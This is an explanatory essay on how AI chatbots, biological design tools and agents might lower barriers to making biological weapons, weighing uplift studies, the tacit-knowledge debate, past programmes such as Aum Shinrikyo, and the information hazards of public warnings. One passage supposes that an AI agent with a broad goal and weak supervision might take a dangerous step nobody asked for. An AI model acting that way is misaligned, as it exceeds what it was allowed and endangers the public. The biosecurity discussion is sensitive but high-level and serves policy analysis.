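# AI agents and biological weapons: the risk, and the problem of warning about it in public

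## What biological weapons require and where AI comes in

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin prepared and used to cause deliberate harm. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, but states and terrorist groups have still pursued them in secret. Several of the best-known attempts failed because the people involved lacked the skill.

Scientists, AI companies and security officials now ask whether artificial intelligence could supply some of that skill. Sir Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in October 2026 that the danger was "not yet realised", but he ranked it above every other misuse of AI, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Warning about the danger is difficult because the details that would make a warning convincing could also help an attacker. The seriousness of both problems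 depends on what a weapons effort involves and which parts of it AI can help with.

### The stages of a weapons effort

A weapons effort runs through roughly six stages: intent, planning, acquisition, production, testing and release. Each has stopped people.

Intent requires both a desire to cause mass harm and a belief that biology is a workable way to do it. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a study of past weapons programmes and how AI might have changed them, Sandbrink (2023) argues that the apparent difficulty of making biological weapons has put people off, especially those with little technical training who could see no clear path. By this account, al-Qaeda made a serious attempt at anthrax only after American officials had talked publicly about the risk of bioterrorism.

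Planners need enough knowledge to choose among many options and to foresee what the later stages will require. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist, but his field was food production, and he tried to learn about weapons agents as he went.

The obstacles at the acquisition stage are partly legal. Governments regulate dangerous materials, and some companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what they order (DNA synthesis screening). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert assessment of AI risks, cites specialists who think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still serious obstacles for novices.

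The most instructive failures came at the production stage. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin in 1995, also had a biological programme, led by a virologist with a doctorate. He apparently had the relevant written protocols but still could not make a key laboratory step work. Iraq's state programme failed at one processing step even though it owned the equipment. Sandbrink's most likely, though unproven, explanation for the cult's failure is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written protocols usually leave out. It ranges from knowing the quirks of a particular laboratory set-up to a technician's muscle memory. How much the need for tacit knowledge still protects the public, and how much of that knowledge AI can convey, is disputed.

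The makers then have to test whether their product works, in secret and without poisoning or infecting themselves. Aum Shinrikyo seems to have misunderstood what it had made. According to one account that Sandbrink cites, the cult's liquid could not have done what its makers wanted even if it had contained the toxin they were after. Competent testing would have revealed this. Release is also difficult, because a material that is dangerous in a flask may do little harm outside it, and small programmes have tended to lack the knowledge needed for large-scale delivery.

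Secrecy makes this harder. The covert Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams and pass knowledge between them while hiding their work. Terrorist attempts have come mostly from tightly run, ideologically uniform groups such as cults, which Sandbrink connects to the need for a sizeable team that keeps quiet.

An attack requires every stage to succeed, so help with only one may make little difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a determined group has an independent 50% chance of success at each of the five stages after intent. Its overall chance would be about 3%. An AI system that made planning certain to succeed would double that to about 6%, while one that raised every stage to 70% would bring it to about 17%. But if production alone had a 1% chance, no amount of help elsewhere could lift the total above 1%. Much of the disagreement about AI is, in effect, about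 which of these cases is closest to reality. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim update from October of that year, notes that AI assistance varies from stage to stage.

### Who might try

How useful the same help is depends on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), covers the main kinds of actor. An untrained individual working alone gains information and troubleshooting help, but still has to do the physical work without experience. An organised group has a better chance of acting on information because its members can pool their skills and equipment.

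AI gives trained biologists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic skills. Some of these biologists work in places that hold dangerous material and can get around checks that would stop an outsider. Safeguards inside an AI model do little about that. State programmes are already so capable that AI adds proportionally less to them. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and good laboratories.

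Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with university-level biology may benefit more from AI than a complete novice, because that person can ask a precise question and notice a bad answer. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, sees the more immediate danger in organisations that already have the resources. She argued in remarks to The Guardian that AI amplifies their expertise rather than replacing it, as the Romanian news site Digi24 reported in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an open question whether novices or experts benefit more.

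Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A chatbot can give a correct and alarming answer and still provide no uplift, if a search engine would have turned up the same thing in the same time. Similarly, a model's high exam score doesn't measure uplift until someone has checked how well people do without the model. Uplift also depends on who is using the AI and at which stage, so a single figure for it means very little.

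### Chatbots, design tools and agents

Three kinds of AI come up in this debate. Chatbots, the most familiar, run on large language models trained mainly on text. They can explain a scientific paper, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they also let a novice find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches would.

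A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological material. Medical researchers use these tools in the search for drugs and vaccines. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The surveyors looked closely at 57 of the most advanced tools and put about 13 of them (23%) in a high-risk group. About eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source, meaning that anyone could download and alter them.

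An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, databases or laboratory software. OpenAI released one called ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It could navigate websites, do multi-step research, run code and analyse data, according to *Risky Business* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. OpenAI classed it as having "High" capability in biology, the company's label for a system that could meaningfully help novices to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but applied the label and the stronger safeguards that go with it as a precaution.

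Agents matter because they connect the other two kinds of system. Many design tools are awkward for non-specialists to use. An agent can take a request in ordinary language, choose a tool, run it and explain the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that few people have studied how much easier this makes things for novices in practice.

### What an agent could do, and what is on the public record

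An agent could have three roles in a weapons effort. It could assist a person who asks the questions, makes the decisions and does the work. It could do the computer work itself, including the literature search, design and analysis. Or it could direct people to do the physical steps.

People have asked AI systems for help with work that may have had a hostile purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Digi24 puts the number of cases at five and notes that legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Police in India also investigated an alleged plot whose members had reportedly consulted chatbots, but nobody has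 established whether the answers helped them. The public evidence does not show that an AI system has helped anyone complete a biological weapon.

Agents already do computer work in ordinary science. Chan and colleagues report research projects and safety tests in which language models wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that then assembled DNA correctly, and in which Claude designed new proteins that worked when scientists tested them. It is much harder to tell from outside whether an agent has done the equivalent for a hostile programme. Anthropic's public claim is about what the use of Claude could have supported, and a state that ran its own copy of an open model would have no reason to announce it.

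The closest documented case of an AI agent directing people in lab work is benign. CRISPR-GPT, a system of several cooperating agents for gene editing, helped plan experiments and write the protocols, and junior researchers then carried out the experiments successfully. The researchers had chosen the goal and knew what the work was for. There is no publicly known case of an agent setting people to work on a weapon, whether or not they understood the purpose of the work.

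In the most extreme scenario, an AI agent starts a biological weapons project without any human instigator. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which treats the risk as serious, states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started such a project on its own, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or released a pathogen. The nearer danger, according to the article, is what it calls reduced friction, meaning that planning, troubleshooting and coordination become easier and cheaper for a person who already means harm. It also raises the possibility that an agent with a broad research goal and weak supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody asked for.

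### More people, or worse weapons

AI might increase the risk by letting more people make the weapons that already exist, or by making possible weapons worse than any that exist now. Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023. He expected language models to widen access, since they spread existing knowledge to people who lack it, and design tools to make more harmful weapons possible, mainly for well-resourced and skilled groups. In his remarks, McCallum also separated the worry that people of low sophistication will gain a capability from the worry that AI will generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

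If the main worry is that AI could give more people access to biological weapons, it makes sense to control what chatbots will answer and to check who orders materials. Those measures do less against a state laboratory with its own supplies and models. Treaties, intelligence work and better vaccines matter more against that threat.

Fears about how severe an AI-designed pathogen could be go well beyond the evidence. Scientists have used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed the result. They also warn against equating novelty with danger. Success at writing a new genetic sequence does not imply success at building a living organism from it, or at giving that organism harmful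 properties.

Sandbrink's distinction was already a simplification, and agents that operate design tools weaken it further, since they could in principle give more people access to the greater potential for harm that these tools create. He foresaw that combination, but his diagram of it assumes that the number of people who want such weapons stays the same. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that more people could be tempted to try making weapons that merely look easier to make. If he is right about that, the diagram understates the problem, and public talk about AI and biological weapons becomes part of the risk.

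### Why it is hard to warn people

Most of the relevant science is dual-use research, meaning its results can serve medicine or defence but also an attacker. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls the technology's security risk severe, but also lists faster drug discovery and better cell therapies among its benefits. A government can't simply ban the subject, and patients would be worse off if scientists stopped publishing on it.

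*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This can include warnings as well as instructions for making a weapon. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to facts already in print can make them more dangerous, because an attacker has many possibilities to consider and a warning may narrow them down.

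Much of the evidence is not public. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) explains that governments and companies keep key findings about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face confidential to prevent misuse. Laws and treaties also restrict the tests that would show how much AI helps with the dangerous work itself, so researchers often measure how much it helps with a similar but harmless task. Outsiders often have no way to check the danger, whether they doubt it or believe in it.

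Suppose a researcher tests a new AI agent and finds that it gets beginners past a step where they used to fail. She writes to a minister that agents are becoming dangerous. The minister's adviser asks which step, how she knows, and whether the beginners could have managed it with a search engine. If she won't say, he sets her letter aside with the many others like it. If she publishes the full record of her test, he can confirm that she is right, but the record could also help anyone stuck at that step. She could announce the result without naming the step, but the adviser would still have only her word for it, and readers with bad intentions would learn that the agent is worth trying.

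## Two views of how far AI lowers the barriers

With only the researcher's word to go on, the minister's adviser would probably fall back on what he already believed about how hard biological weapons are to make. If he asked specialists, some would say that the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts are becoming easier to overcome, partly because of AI. Others would say that the main obstacles are physical and practical, so even very good advice from an AI system would leave most of them in place.

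Neither camp thinks that getting a correct answer from a chatbot is the same as having a weapon, or claims that AI could never matter. They disagree about how much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in things that one person could explain to another.

### Why some think the barriers are falling

AI companies test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. Even if a model does well on these tests, the company may reason that an attacker would still need practical skill that no model can teach. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) call such assessments flawed and warn that they may create a false sense of security.

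Brent and McKelvey's argument depends on how much laboratory know-how people can't put into words. They break that know-how down into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives, coping with practical constraints and working out why a step has failed. They think that people can describe these abilities, and that a language model can therefore offer guidance on them. On this account, the craft that only a mentor seemed able to teach consists largely of good advice given at the right moment.

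Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo's government quarter in 2011, as evidence that an untrained person can get a long way alone. Breivik had no real scientific training. He taught himself difficult chemistry from material on the internet, kept notes on what went wrong, and built a working bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey spend a whole chapter on him and rate his chemistry as more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. For them, the case shows that a determined person can pick up practical skill without a teacher and, if the comparison of difficulty holds, suggests that the same could happen in biology.

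Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding laboratory task involving a virus. They report that the models gave accurate instructions, and conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If they were right about these models, which are now old, the risk today is presumably greater.

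If this view is right, a developer can't use tacit knowledge to justify releasing a capable model with light safeguards. The number of potential attackers would depend more on motive, persistence and access to materials than on training. Brent and McKelvey call for new tests based on the practical elements of success, but warn that better tests may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The step from Breivik's chemistry to biology is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, said that makers of biological weapons need "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas he thought a suitably trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The quotation comes from *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a press report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published his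 study.

Breivik is also an awkward example because his manifesto recommended biological weapons too, yet the weapon he built was a bomb. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained biological weapons or had the ability to make them. He may never have tried, so this doesn't show that making them was too hard for him.

The conversations with the models have a separate limit. They record the answers a model can give to researchers who are able to judge them, but even a closer reading of the transcripts won't show whether an untrained person could act on those answers.

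Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) raises a similar worry more cautiously. The company singles out biology for two reasons. An infection can spread far beyond its first victims, so the worst case is worse than for weapons with local effects. And some of the material obstacles that happened to protect the public have shrunk as made-to-order DNA has become cheaper and laboratory supplies more standardised. Anthropic also thinks AI differs in kind from earlier sources of information, because websites contradict each other and cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong halfway through.

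Anthropic ran a small test of the tacit-knowledge objection in 2024. Eight people did basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, and the company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may hold people back less than many suppose. If beginners can manage with only the internet, though, the barrier is low even without a chatbot, which weakens the case against AI in particular. The tasks were also easy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial in which few novices, with or without LLM help, finished a harder sequence of tasks.

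Anthropic classes the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability and high-impact, and admits that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk and even about whether anyone can estimate it. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on AI making an attack likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI added one in ten thousand to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people. That would be 1,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify considerable inconvenience for users. But nobody knows the true figure. If it were one in a hundred million, the expected toll would be a tenth of a death a year, which would justify very little inconvenience.

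Others in this camp use stronger language. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who grant that some people can't get into the right laboratories but insist that "those barriers are falling apart". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange, describes the old reassurance from tacit knowledge as "crumbling", because AI models now beat leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A good score on such a test does suggest that experts can write down more of their expertise than people used to assume. But a written test can only measure skills that can be put into words, so the score doesn't show whether beginners fail because they lack the skills that can't.

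The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen also takes this side, though most of his 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, presents evidence against it. After 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction. By his account, terrorists have since managed only crude chemical weapons that killed few people. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but couldn't build an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction.

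Bergen thinks AI may change this, partly because militants are often well educated and partly because the people raising the alarm now run AI companies rather than governments. Neither reason is very strong. In his earlier study of 79 jihadists, engineering was the most popular subject among those who had been to university, and engineers are about as new to a biology laboratory as anyone else. AI executives know their models well, but they aren't necessarily experts on what stops a weapons programme.

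### Whether to worry first about experts

Anthropic's tests, like much of the public debate, focus on people with little training. Some biosecurity writers think this is the wrong group to watch, because a biologist who knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer will get useful help from a model well before a beginner does. If a developer tightens its safeguards only when a model can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work, people with partial training will already have had help from that model, or an earlier one, with whatever they were stuck on.

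The few known cases are consistent with this. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. A virologist ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme.

The natural reply is that people without expertise far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to commit mass murder with a pathogen if they had the means. A country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them. If 200,000 of the country's people were biologists with doctorates, the expected number among those biologists would be 0.2. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each malicious biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each of the 300.

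Whether beginners' greater numbers make them the larger danger depends on how likely they are to succeed. If a beginner's chance is one in a million, a biologist needs only a 0.15% chance, 1,500 times higher, to offset the difference in numbers. If AI raised the beginner's chance to one in a thousand, beginners would be the greater danger even if every malicious biologist succeeded. The case for watching experts is therefore strongest while beginners have almost no chance, and it weakens as models improve. The calculation also assumes that malice is equally common in both groups and that nobody recruits experts. Aum Shinrikyo deliberately recruited scientists, which would make experts with bad intentions less rare than the calculation implies.

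The most questionable premise is that experts lack something a model can give them. Ivins had skill, equipment and access to secure laboratories, so it is unclear how a chatbot would have helped him. The argument is stronger for people between novice and expert, such as someone trained in a neighbouring field who is stuck on one unfamiliar step. Chan and colleagues also suspected that people with university-level biology might gain more than complete novices. If so, a developer that bases its capability threshold (the level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards) on what novices can do will react late. Checks on who may use a model would also be less effective than people hope, because many of these users would have respectable credentials.

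### Why others think the barriers are physical and practical

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) asked whether published research offers a sound account of how AI would lead to a biological attack, and whether anyone has tested that account properly. Their answer to both was more or less no, and they judged the research to be at an early stage, often speculative and limited in method.

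Chatbots are usually said to help an attacker plan by providing better information. Peppin and colleagues found four studies in which volunteers played attackers. The most alarming one had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much AI added. Two others found no statistically significant benefit from AI. In the fourth, a report on its Claude 3 model, Anthropic claimed a minor benefit but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the claim. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

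Their deeper complaint is that nobody had studied how better information affects the stages after planning. An attacker still has to obtain materials, work in a well-equipped laboratory and release the result. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They use the figure to reassure, but one of their sources is Senate testimony by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who used it to warn about the spread of pandemic agents.

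Peppin and colleagues are also skeptical of fears about biological design tools. Predictions from these tools often fail in the laboratory. The data needed to improve them is expensive and scattered, and much of it is privately held. Using the tools well also takes expertise, so they think the risk lies mainly with states and other sophisticated users.

If Peppin and colleagues are right, governments have directed much of their attention to the wrong tests. A regulator would learn little about weapons by quizzing a general chatbot on biology. Peppin and colleagues would rather researchers study every step from the intention to attack to the release of a weapon, ask where AI changes anything, and focus most on models built or adapted for biological work.

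Peppin and colleagues call the existing studies immature, yet rely on them to say that current models pose no immediate risk. The four studies are too small and narrow to establish a danger or rule one out. They are also dated, since the newest model they name is Claude 3, from 2024. Peppin and colleagues partly concede the point, describing harm from AI as a future risk and calling outright dismissal irresponsible.

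Peppin and colleagues disagree with Anthropic partly about who bears the burden of proof. They quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to one of its models because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Each side could therefore read the same inconclusive trial as support for its position. Both also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI models and so does Cohere, where Peppin and two of his co-authors work.

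People who study old weapons programmes make a more concrete case, because they can identify the obstacle and show how it affected those programmes. The best known is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* identifies tacit knowledge as the main obstacle to making these weapons, according to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary.

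In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Even with these instructions and the support of a state, the staff there could not make it work. A team from the institute had to travel to the plant and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant, its people and local conditions then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort lasted five years, and the final weapon differed from the original design.

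She uses cases like this to argue that tacit knowledge comes in several forms, and that no single person has all of it. One kind belongs to an individual, who may be unaware of doing anything special and can pass it on only by working beside someone for a long time. Another kind is held jointly by a team, which loses it when the members separate. An organisation's habits can also help or hinder learning, and covert programmes tend to hinder it because secrecy keeps people apart.

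Ben Ouagrham-Gormley directly answers the argument Brent and McKelvey make. She objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that could all be written down, and then find that AI can supply them. In her view, a beginner can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and even flawless advice is only another set of instructions. An expert can judge the advice but still has to try it.

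Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes the same case from laboratory experience. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and failing under supervision, and reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to master even a basic manual skill. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on her essay that this was an exaggeration, and that ordinary coordination and first-year university chemistry were enough for most tasks. Neither offers measurements, which could settle the point.

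Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have expected each advance, from synthetic biology to gene editing, to make biological weapons easy for untrained people to produce. According to a 2024 summary of her views by George Mason University, new tools, including AI, also create problems that take new expertise to solve. Vogel, in *AI and bio-threat assessments*, accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thinks the possibility is still distant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has pointed out that scientific theory has rarely led to an actual biological weapon.

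If this camp is right, the most useful policies interrupt learning and coordination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls, which force a covert programme to assemble mismatched equipment and then spend time making it work. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because even the fear of a visit has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy stocks. She argues that new rules for AI should wait until somebody has observed what scientists can and can't do with it.

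This argument relies heavily on the Soviet example, and a small group might not resemble a Soviet plant. Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon fit for a state's arsenal. Terrorists could settle for something cruder and less reliable, so the five years are a poor guide to how long they would need. A written protocol also can't answer questions. The visiting scientists presumably contributed some manual skill, but they must also have helped explain why things failed, which is the sort of help a good model offers. Nobody can now say how much of their contribution was of each kind. The failed predictions since the 1980s are a reason for caution about the next one, though none of those earlier tools gave beginners anyone to ask.

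### What each side takes from Aum Shinrikyo

Both camps cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo because there are so few cases to study. Much of what they know about its biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), for which the research team interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, thinks its findings are both reassuring and worrying.

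By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it worked on biological ones on and off from 1990 to 1993. As far as anyone can tell, it harmed nobody with them. Bleek describes the failure as overdetermined, meaning that several things went wrong and any one of them might have been enough. If the cult had solved its first problem, it would probably have failed at the next. People who stress practical barriers find this reassuring, because they see a chain of difficult stages in which an adviser who helped with one would have changed little.

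Aum's failure may be a poor guide to how hard biological weapons are to make. Bleek judges that the cult's struggles owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. One product had no effect in animal tests, and members accidentally exposed to it did not fall ill, but the cult still released large quantities. Work started and stopped on the leader's whim. A more patient group might not repeat these mistakes, and someone who thinks the barriers are falling can add that an AI model offers patient help and a second opinion at any hour. The cult also persisted, turning to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

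The strength of the Aum case as evidence depends partly on how much expertise the cult had. Olvera lists microbiologists among its members and concludes that even specialists failed because they lacked hands-on experience. Bleek is more specific about the man in charge, who had studied veterinary medicine and then virology and had no practical feel for working with bacteria. By that description, he was a trained scientist working just outside his field. Aum would then be weak evidence about beginners, and somewhat better evidence for those who worry about partly trained users with one particular gap in their expertise.

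Advice would have fixed only some of the cult's problems. A competent adviser could have told its members that their results meant they had nothing worth releasing. But they already had those results and carried on, so it is unclear whether they would have listened. Fear of discovery caused other problems that no adviser could have fixed. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers in case someone traced the purchase, and it once dismantled its facilities because it expected a police raid.

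Bleek warns against generalising from one very strange group, but he records a detail that bears on public warnings. The cult's leader decided, after his followers had failed repeatedly, that American talk about bioterrorism must be a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof, which no amount of data will settle. The rest of the disagreement is about things researchers can measure.

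The most basic question is whether AI lets untrained people complete difficult laboratory work that they would fail at with only the internet. Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that it should. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect beginners to make mistakes they can't describe to a model, and to accept bad advice because they don't recognise it. Well-written plans would not settle the question, since both sides already accept that models can help people write.

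For trained people, the question is how much time a model saves them and whether it helps them complete steps outside their specialism. This is harder to study because experts differ from one another more than beginners do. The answer still matters, because if models helped experts a lot and novices not at all, Peppin and colleagues would be right about lone amateurs, but developers would have set their warning thresholds in the wrong place.

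Agents could undermine both positions. The claim that every new tool demands new expertise assumes that a person must operate the tool, but an agent may do that instead. Olvera notes that today's automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new kind of work, but even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the middle position that AI may not transform the risk but could gradually lower the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated. When Peppin and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no public experiments on whether someone could use AI to misdirect an automated laboratory.

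## The case for keeping details back

Experiments could settle this dispute, but the people who ran them would face the same problem as the researcher who wrote to the minister. Sceptics would ask for the details that an attacker could use.

Publishing those details would do little for an attacker if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the barriers, but it could do a great deal if Brent and McKelvey are right. The people with the most alarming evidence therefore have, by their own reasoning, the strongest reason to withhold it, which is frustrating for anyone who doubts them.

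Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that biological information now worries security specialists more than biological materials do. They reject the common view that the task is just to find the right balance between openness and secrecy. No clear line separates safe findings from dangerous ones, and whether a fact is dangerous can depend on who reads it.

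### How true information can do harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what kind of information is passed on. He calls specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail, because a well-prepared person may be able to work out the rest. Merely proving that something is possible can help an attacker, who no longer has to wonder whether years of work will come to nothing. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a danger that is already public. Bostrom also concludes that the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weakness, the more useful their findings are to an enemy.

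The researcher who tested a new agent could create any of these hazards. Her full transcripts would be a data hazard, and announcing only her result would be an idea hazard. Even a vague warning about a neglected gap in a country's defences could create an attention hazard.

Readers can do damage without malice. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing for the effective altruism community, worry as much about careless people who pick up an idea without its warnings as about malicious ones. They cite a rabbit disease that spread through New Zealand in 1997, after the government refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it.

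Details that supply a missing step matter most for tests of AI. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous while many others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Suppose a detail raises a group's chance of success at one stage from 1% to 50%. If the group is certain to succeed at every other stage, its overall chance also rises from 1% to 50%. If it has only a 1% chance at each of two other stages, the same detail raises its overall chance from one in a million to one in 20,000. Someone who publishes the detail doesn't know which of these groups will read it.

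Lewis and colleagues add that the hardest piece to obtain may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. This is a problem for anyone studying uplift, because a full record of an AI system coaching a beginner through a failed procedure might contain very little new science and still provide the know-how that someone lacks.

Lewis and colleagues partly accept the objection that a serious attacker would work all this out anyway. They think people can share an easily discovered hazard widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since defenders gain and the attackers probably know about it already. When the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never reach the same easy insight alone. The case for silence is therefore stronger against amateurs than against states, and it depends on the question that divided the two camps.

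Others object that repeating an experiment is much harder than reading about it. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall examined the recreation of an extinct relative of smallpox and concluded that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication. Gronvall also co-wrote the paper with Lewis, and the two positions are reasonably compatible. DiEuliis and colleagues thought the difficulty would limit misuse by some types of attacker, and they were describing the technology of 2017. Anyone deciding whether to publish has to consider how hard the work will be for as long as the paper remains available.

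### Why publication is hard to undo

A researcher can't undo publication, because a journal can't retrieve the copies of a paper even if it retracts it. If she is unsure about a finding, she can wait and decide later whether to publish.

Late attempts to suppress information can make things worse. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud public argument over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to the paper and reveals to attackers which approach the experts fear. It may also reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

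Information can also become more dangerous with age. Crawford and colleagues note that scientists put genetic sequences online when nobody could build an organism from one, and that the technology to do so came later. A researcher deciding what to publish therefore has to forecast what readers will be able to do with it in ten years, and may well forecast poorly. Lewis and colleagues think such uncertainty should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But they also conclude that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable, which supports the case for publishing the results of a good uplift trial.

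Silence can also do lasting harm, because defenders can't recover lost time. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently didn't neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until somebody had developed a treatment. This seemingly responsible decision also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the alarm was at least partly mistaken.

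Defenders of secrecy can reply that the worst outcome in that case was limited. Lewis and colleagues judged it to be a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and so thought the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. They thought disclosure needed a stronger justification for an Australian experiment on a mouse virus, because a malicious person might have applied the insight to smallpox. On this reasoning, the size of the worst case matters as much as its probability, and there must be a much better reason to publish a finding about pandemic pathogens than one about a toxin that can't spread from person to person.

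### Putting public facts together

A document that contains only public facts may still save an attacker months of work, because whoever wrote it has already found the relevant facts, seen that they belong together and judged which of them to trust. People often defend publishing by saying that everything in the document was already public, but that defence would be sound only if access to each fact were the only obstacle.

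The best-known example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, but think it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong.

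The horsepox work is a milder example from biology. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) treats it as an information hazard because, after scientists published their methods, news coverage spelled out the implications. This spread potentially harmful information far beyond the specialists who could have worked it out for themselves.

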